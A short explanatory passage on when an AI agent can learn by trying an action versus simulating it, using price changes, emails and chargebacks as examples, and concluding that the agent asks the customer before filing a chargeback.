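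Trying an action is most useful when the agent can undo it. A seller can lower a price the next day, but an agent can't unsend an email, and a chargeback may take months to resolve. Simulation is more useful for actions like these, where learning by trying is too risky, but a wrong forecast also does the most harm there. Even if every simulated response to a chargeback looks acceptable, the agent should still ask the customer before filing it.
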